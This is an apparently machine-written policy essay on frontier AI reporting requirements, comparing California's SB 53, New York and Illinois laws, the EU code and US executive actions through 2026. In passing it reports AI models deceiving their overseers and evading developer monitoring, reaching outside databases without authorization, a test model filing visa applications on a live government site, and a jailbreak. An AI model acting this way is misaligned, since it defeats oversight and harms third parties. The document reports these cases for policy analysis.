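# Government reporting requirements for frontier AI: useful information for security agencies against the burden on companies

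## What AI companies know that governments do not

A reporting requirement for frontier AI legally obliges companies that train the most capable AI models to give a government specified information about those models, either confidentially or publicly. The usual reason is national security. A model that finds flaws in software can help intruders as readily as defenders, and the people who trained it will normally learn this before any official does. Supporters think a short report could give officials much of the information they lack. Opponents doubt that officials would do much with it and object to the burden on companies. The debate is mostly American, because most of the companies are in the United States and federal policy there has changed direction more than once since 2023.

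### Where the knowledge comes from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, "general-purpose" meaning that one model can do tasks as different as drafting a contract, writing a program and operating a computer. The company that trains such a model is its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples from March 2025 by Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The list of companies changes more slowly because developing a leading system from scratch is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

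A developer learns different things at different stages. In planning, it settles how many chips to use and for how long, which fixes the training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that will go into training the model. Take a run with round, invented figures. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

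100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The real figures sit in a company's budget months before the model exists.

During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training (further training after the main run) and from extra computation when the model is used. The amount of training compute a company plans to use therefore reveals less about the finished model than it once did.

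Next, staff test the model for dangerous abilities. Their results are the best evidence anyone has about a new model, but that evidence is not very good. Performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

Developers often start using a model inside the company before the public sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal use differs from what customers get. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company can give these systems permissions that no outside user has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs.

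Once a company releases a model, users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors start producing evidence about it, and an agency can buy access. But only the developer sees the full logs of who tried to misuse the model and how. Outsiders see almost no evidence of how companies use models internally. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal systems, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

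### What a security agency might want to know

Security agencies are public bodies that protect against national-security threats. The relevant ones in the United States include the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and secures military and intelligence systems; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence services. Five kinds of nonpublic information held by AI companies could matter to these agencies.

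Planned training runs are the earliest information a company could report. If an agency knew in March that the run in the example above would end in June, it could have testers ready. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments should also know about hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

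Companies also have the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A biodefense official would want the test results behind those decisions, to see how much of the uncertainty came from warning signs in the models and how much from weak tests.

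Internal use is harder to observe from outside. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both remarks are public, but details such as whether a model can start a training run without a person's approval are private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies, and who governs their use.

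A developer knows how its model weights are protected, including how many employees can copy them and whether an outsider has tried to. This information loses most of its value once something has gone wrong. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe three emergency scenarios, including one in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system. They warn that such a theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond.

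Companies also know about incidents, events that cause harm or nearly do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. An agency would want to know what OpenAI's staff found and whether other companies' models might do the same thing.

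Governments also know things that companies do not. For example, an intelligence service may know which foreign group is trying to get into a company's data center. Some things are unknown to both, because a developer cannot report what it never tested for.

### Five channels

Such facts can reach a government in five ways, which differ mainly in who chooses what officials get to see.

| Channel | What reaches the government | Who chooses the content | Example |
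|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Whatever the developer publishes for everyone | The developer, above any legal minimum | Safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025 |
| Confidential report | Stated facts, usually on a schedule, for officials only | The law sets the topics; the developer writes the text | Quarterly summaries on internal use under California's SB 53 |
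| Incident report | Notice of one event within a fixed time | The developer judges whether the event qualifies | 15 days in California's law, 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act |
| Access to the model | The model itself | Officials pick the tests | Federal testing agreements with developers |
| Officials on site | Whatever inspectors see and hear | Inspectors, within their powers | Federal inspectors at nuclear plants; for AI, only proposals |

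Each reporting requirement also needs a trigger, the fact that makes a report due. The trigger can be an amount of training compute, a company's revenue, a test result or an incident.

Further down the table, officials rely less on the developer's own account and intrude more on the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither the California nor the New York law has a mechanism for independent verification; officials receive summaries of risk, not the underlying test data. Officials who test a model themselves can check claims about what it can do, but not how the company uses its own copy or how well it guards the weights. To check those, they would need documents, interviews or officials stationed at the company. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees, inspectors inside the companies, and a hotline staffed by people who know AI. The hotline supplements the five channels,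 since its information comes from a worried employee and may reach officials against the company's wishes.

### Which agencies receive what

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under separate agreements with their developers. NIST's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026).

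The NSA's role is newer. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government early access to those models, but the order does not require them to. The order also put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA and CISA. Through it, CISA learns about flaws to patch, which is valuable, but it does not learn about the models.

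The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has more of a political role than a reporting one. He chairs the White House task force that agreed safety deadlines with six companies in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, including one to hire an outside auditor but none to send the auditor's findings to the government.

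In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. No federal statute written for frontier AI requires a developer to report any of the five kinds of fact to a security agency.

Britain has put more of the technical work in one body, the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests models, studies safeguards and works with the country's security services. It too has relied on developers' consent rather than a legal power to demand a model. Its access may also depend on American policy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

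### Useful information, intervention and burden

For a reporting requirement, information is useful if it can change an agency's decision. An agency that already tests every new model gains nothing from notice that a large one is coming, except perhaps easier scheduling. If the agency has only enough staff for two tests a month, it may gain a great deal from the same notice, which affects which two models it tests.

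The decision need not be dramatic. Intervention covers at least five things, from mild to severe:

- a question to the developer;
- a test of the model by officials;
- a warning to defenders, such as hospitals and banks that need to patch their systems;
- a security order, which makes the developer protect its weights or restrict access more tightly;
- a block on release.

Weak evidence can justify a phone call to a company, but blocking a model takes much stronger evidence. Severe measures have already been used. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration, without any general licensing law, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities.

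A report can also be useful by giving officials good reason not to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose harmful or pointless measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Accurate information eases both problems, but an inaccurate report can suggest that intervention is needed when it is not.

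The burden of a reporting requirement on a developer consists of staff time, delay, legal risk and the exposure of secrets. Delay may matter more than staff time when a finished model has to wait while officials read reports or run tests. Legal risk arises because a written statement to one official can become evidence for another. The public, as well as the company, has an interest in protecting secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

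A voluntary arrangement does not remove these burdens. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. So a fair comparison weighs the burden of a legal duty against that of the cooperation that would happen without one.

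### US policy from 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order that, in the summary of the law firm Linklaters, imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements with NIST.
- September 2024: The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports, which it never made final.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked the 2023 order.
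- September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.
- May 2026: CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access.
- August 2026: Companies accepted the resulting framework, which the administration did not plan to publish, as Fortune (2026) reported.
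- September 2026: Six companies signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.
- October 2026: Trump named Clayton to lead the task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
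- December 2026: The White House published deadlines for the accord, with auditors due by December 31 and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

There are three competing positions on what should follow. Some want a short mandatory report, so that officials get a few facts even when a company would rather not share them. *The Closing Window* treats mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware as the minimum. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary cooperation, although the September accord left open that its steps might become law. Others want direct government access, with officials testing the models themselves or working inside the companies, because they do not think an agency should have to rely on a developer's description of its own model.

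## The case for a short mandatory report

Under a short mandatory report, every developer of a frontier model would give the government the same few facts, at set times or after certain events. It would not need permission to train or release anything. Much of the argument appears in the opening findings of California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53 for short. The case rests on five premises:

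1. Developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are.
2. Officials have to make decisions before anyone can prove harm.
3. A few standard facts would narrow the officials' uncertainty.
4. A legal duty reaches careless companies as well as careful ones.
5. Companies have already collected most of the facts, so reporting them should cost little.

### Objections to the premises

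Companies clearly hold evidence that would be useful to security agencies. A company may know, without relying on pre-release tests, that someone copied its model weights last week, or that its internal model can start a training run without a person's approval. These are among the facts an agency would most like to have. Pre-release tests are unreliable, so a critic can fairly argue that reporting their results would make shaky findings look official. But an official still learns something from reading that a developer could not rule out a dangerous ability, provided the developer writes it that plainly.

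The claim that officials must decide before harm is proven worries people who expect them to decide badly, because a government could then intervene on the basis of a hypothetical scenario. Wasil and colleagues do argue from hypothetical scenarios, which they require only to be plausible. In one, a company finds that its new model speeds up its research tenfold, and tests suggest that the model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company uses the model for AI research anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. Nobody has been harmed yet, so a government that waited for harm would have no reason to look into it.

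Bommasani and colleagues also count modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harm, because the science of testing AI is too immature to provide anything like medicine's randomized trials.

Reporting requirements probably do push governments toward action, because an official who reads an alarming report and does nothing will have to justify that if the model later causes harm. Supporters' usual answer to the worry about bad decisions, that a duty to report restricts nothing, is therefore a little too simple. A better answer is that governments act early even without such a duty. The Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model without any federal reporting law. Such a law would affect how much officials know when they take a step like that.

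Whether a few standard facts would narrow the uncertainty is the shakiest part of the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new frontier model in 20 has an ability dangerous enough to need an agency's attention. Developers' reports flag 80% of those models, and also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The reports flag 40 of these, along with 95 of the 950 harmless models. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

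40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The probability that an unflagged model is dangerous is 10 / (10 + 855), or about 1%. An agency that began with an estimate of 5% for every model can now choose which models to test, but a flag alone isn't enough to justify blocking a release, because seven in ten of the flagged models are harmless.

Real reports might be much worse than this. Lawyers would help write them, and they tend to mention every conceivable risk. If developers flagged every model, the chance would stay at 5%, and the agency would have more paperwork but no new information. Standard questions also miss risks that nobody thought to ask about. Supporters can reply that a short report only has to prompt a closer look. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes such a process, in which the government's national security experts could propose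 further tests when a report reveals new cyber or biological capabilities. That makes the premise easier to defend, but the report is then useful only if somebody can follow it up.

The argument for mandatory reporting starts with companies' uneven behavior. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. A company with something to hide can also stay silent when reporting is voluntary.

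In practice, however, a legal duty may burden careful companies more than careless ones. A careful company looks harder for problems, so it has more to report and may face questions that a company with less thorough tests avoids. Lawmakers can reduce this unfairness by punishing misleading statements and making honest ones safer. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to complying with its AI Act, includes a recital that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California bans misleading statements but has no such clause. Neither measure does much about a company that truthfully reports no problems because it did not look for them.

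Some of the facts that the report would contain are already public. Kolt and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported part of what they were proposing. But companies tend to publish when they release a model, which is late for an agency that wants to prepare, and they publish little about internal use. These gaps are an answer to critics who ask why the government needs a law to get facts that already exist. The more serious objection is cost. Even if an engineer has already written a fact down, lawyers and executives have to turn it into a statement that the company can safely make to the government. The report therefore might not be cheap, even though it would require little new research.

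### From a long list to a short law

Early proposals called for more than a short report. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, sorted the information by who should see it. Details of development and deployment, including upcoming training runs, would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Test results, dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, incidents and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive such information only if it contributed some, so no company could learn from its rivals' incidents while hiding its own.

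The government's share of the information was large, including the model architecture, data, training techniques and reward functions for each current and upcoming training run. Much of this might be more useful to a spy than to an official. The paper also acknowledges that its categories overlap. A method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a valuable capability, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. The paper's suggestion that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies each receive the information in their own field, instead of one body receiving everything, suits a shorter report well.

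Wasil and colleagues proposed interviews, a hotline and inspectors, which go well beyond a report. They also wanted officials to decide in advance which warning signs would activate an emergency plan. Doing so would make even a very short report more useful, because officials can use a fact more easily when they have already decided how they would respond to it.

California came to its shorter list after a failed attempt at regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He then convened the experts, Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California Report. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended published information, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation, and a system for reporting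 harmful events after release, an approach they called "trust but verify." They added that existing regulators might be able to act on some of those reports without new powers over AI.

In July 2025, a month after that report appeared, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would have required only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of each model's tests. It would also have made it illegal for them to lie about compliance. Anthropic presumably thought it could afford to comply, but its proposal is weaker evidence about what smaller rivals could afford. Because the proposal relied mainly on publication, it would have given security agencies little information that wasn't also available to the public.

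SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, and required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail." The final law has no audit requirement, and it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

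### SB 53, provision by provision

The act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers," which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

These companies must assess "catastrophic risk," which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition seems to exclude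 attacks in which a hacker closely directs the model, even though security agencies worry a great deal about that use.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers an ability dangerous and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use. It has to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the justification for it within 30 days. The state sets no thresholds of its own, so a developer could comply by choosing a lax standard and meeting it.

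Whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, which gives officials no time to prepare. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years, but the act gives no official an express right to read it.

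Every three months, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The act sets no minimum content for an assessment, so the developer decides what to include. Its published framework has to explain how it assesses these risks, so it could not easily skip the work, but if the assessment has little substance, the summary will too. The office's online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts these summaries and incident reports.

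Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The report to the state really is short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Only four kinds of event qualify:

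- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

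The law's wording on stolen weights is odd from a security agency's point of view. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition that also counts thefts leading to property damage, but that definition does not apply to the reporting duty. In the reporting definition, only the item on deception requires no injury or damage, so it is the only one that can give early warning.

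The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a company fails to publish required documents, doesn't report an incident, makes misleading statements or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies it is trivial. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face the penalty.

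Employees may therefore matter more than fines. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Other staff, including most engineers, must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

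Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the summaries to personnel who need to know what is in them.

California may, but does not have to, pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government after it has "strongly" considered the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not cover the internal-use summaries, which a federal agency would find hardest to replace from other sources. The act leaves unclear whether the state could share them on another legal basis. A federal security agency could therefore receive nothing that California collects unless a state official decides to send it or an employee contacts the agency.

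California has prepared for a federal reporting requirement. The office can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer that meets it also satisfies the state's incident rule. If Congress set such a standard, companies might not have to report the same incident twice.

### What other governments receive

New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions, including the narrow list of incidents. Signing the EU's code, by contrast, is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

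| Government | Who receives the reports | Deadline for incidents | What it gets that California does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | – |
| New York, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Ownership details and named contacts; copies of incident reports made under a federal scheme |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The emergency management and homeland security agency; the attorney general | 72 hours | Ownership details and named contacts; a redacted copy of a yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
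| EU code | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The unredacted safety framework; a report on each model before it goes on the market |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), starts the 72 hours for reporting an incident as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The state may also send internal-use summaries to other government bodies, so a federal agency could get from New York what California's clause leaves out. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit those summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The office can also add reporting duties by regulation, for example to learn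 what happened after an incident. However, the act has no whistleblower section of its own.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor will see unredacted documents and check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework and the act's transparency rules. The state gets a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days after the company receives it. This should make it harder for a company to misdescribe its practices. But a clean audit would not show that a model is safe, because the company still writes the framework.

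The EU code gives officials the earliest information. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They also send their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Samwald and colleagues required the framework to include a forecast of when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. An agency that needs months to hire specialists or develop a test could use such a forecast, but none of the three American laws requires anything similar.

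The code also asks companies to send updates every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the chain of events and the root cause. In California, a developer may amend its first report but does not have to. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and mentions no requirement that anyone be injured. The European rule therefore seems to cover some thefts of model weights that the American definitions miss.

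### The first year of SB 53

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put the law into practice that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and think the need for that evidence has grown. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

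According to the study, California still has to build up the evaluation and assessment of models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The government needs more information about incidents because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A model breaking into somebody's database counts only if the consequences are extreme or the model also deceived its developer.

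Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. This description fits the California Report's recommendations better than the law the legislature passed, SB 53, which has no mechanism for independent verification, as Kwon and Casper noted. For now, checking a company's claims depends on employees who speak up, outside researchers who test released models, and an attorney general willing to sue.

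The study's contributors know the subject well, partly because several of them helped to shape it. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code. Three other contributors have changed jobs since working on the study. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and belonged to Carnegie's writing group, joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, from the advisory group, joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. People this close to a policy have some reason to see promise in it, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

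The law's first public figures on incidents are due on January 1, 2027, and will cover only the reports that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, combined and anonymized. CalMatters reporter Johnson (2025) pointed out that the public will not learn which models were involved. If the total is low, it will be hard to tell whether little went wrong or most of what went wrong did not meet the law's definition of an incident.

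## The case for voluntary cooperation

The federal government has so far relied mostly on asking AI companies for information rather than requiring it. At the start of Executive Order 14409, President Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." People who hold this view still want officials to be informed, but they think companies will tell the government more, and sooner, if no law forces them to.

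Part of the argument is that so few companies are involved. Five have testing agreements with CAISI, and six signed the September accord. An official who hears that a new model can break into banks could call all of them in an afternoon and ask follow-up questions, which a form does not allow.

Voluntary cooperation may also encourage candor. Engineers may tell someone they trust about a result they only half understand, whereas lawyers would keep it out of a legally required statement until the company was sure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety official. But volunteering the information does not remove that risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that data they share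 with the government about software flaws could later be subpoenaed. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may shield some of that data, and it does not require anyone to share. So a statute can sometimes make companies more candid than an informal conversation can.

Supporters also say that questions set in law go out of date. California defined its four kinds of reportable incident in 2025, before models began accessing outside databases without permission. Officials who rely on voluntary cooperation can change their questions within a day.

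The final argument concerns competition with China. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists keeping the country's lead in AI as one of its aims. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. This is a good argument against delaying a finished model, but a much weaker one against requiring a short report, which a company can send while it keeps working. The argument also applies to the administration's own voluntary program, which involves delaying finished models.

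CAISI's testing agreements, which began in 2024, are the earliest evidence that AI companies will cooperate when asked. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner describes that announcement as the trigger for the order.

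In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing an earlier version of the AI executive order after it had already invited top AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein, attributes the reversal to a few last-minute calls, even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority. Companies can use informal calls to influence policy, just as officials can. One complaint about the draft was probably how long the government would have early access to models. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and BGR found only one other notable change, a consulting role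 for the Secretary of Commerce.

Under the order that Trump signed on June 2, early access works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
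3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Companies and agencies that search the same software for flaws can use the order's clearinghouse to divide the work, confirm that flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Separately, CISA has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, which may include covered models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

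Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on early access authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The law and policy site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without a statute authorizing it. But the clause limits only the interpretation of that section and leaves the government's other powers unchanged.

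For a security agency, the order provides good information on a narrow subject. Officials get the model itself, so they do not have to trust the developer's description of it, and they can test it on classified problems that no company has seen. However, the threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers. The 30 days are also counted back from the first release to outside partners, by which time the developer may have used the model internally for months. The order does not cover reporting on how companies use their models internally, how they protect the weights, or what has gone wrong.

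### From invitations to demands

The administration went well beyond invitations over the next four months, but only one of its main steps clearly bound a company in law.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Invited developers to offer early access | None |
| June 12 | Restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | Binding, under export controls |
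| By June 26 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | None |
| August | Finished the early-access framework but did not publish it | None; companies take part by choice |
| September | Reached an accord with six companies | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| October 9 | Told companies to report incidents immediately | None established |
| October 16 | Published guidance on incidents in training and testing | None |

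The Congressional Research Service describes the action against Anthropic as a required suspension, while the Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The sequence of events in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) reconciles the two accounts, since the suspension followed from an export restriction. Fable 5 went live on Tuesday, June 9. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs a license for a particular export. The letter restricted foreign access, and by Friday the model was offline for everyone, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign.

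Schneider reports that concern about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the intervention. If so, informal channels brought officials a warning within days, though it came from another company. They also led to one of the most severe interventions available, without a published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify it.

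OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. Before launching GPT-5.6, it showed the government its plans and what the model could do. At the government's request, it then released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners, and told officials who they were. According to Conner, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. The government got a detailed preview of a frontier model without any reporting law. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its main product for resisting a vague safety concern, so outsiders can't tell how much of its openness came from trust.

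In August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework for early access, but it did not release the text, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies in the program can presumably read the terms, but a start-up that might build a covered model next year may not be able to.

The September accord shifted the focus from sharing models to how companies run themselves, as companies promised internal controls and outside audits. It might also lead to an industry regulator. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could write technical rules faster than Congress, but its own rules would determine whether it told a security agency anything its members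 wanted to keep quiet.

### The October directive

After Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live government website, Clayton's Super Intelligence Force directed developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm quickly. (The name follows an order that had federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.) The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections.

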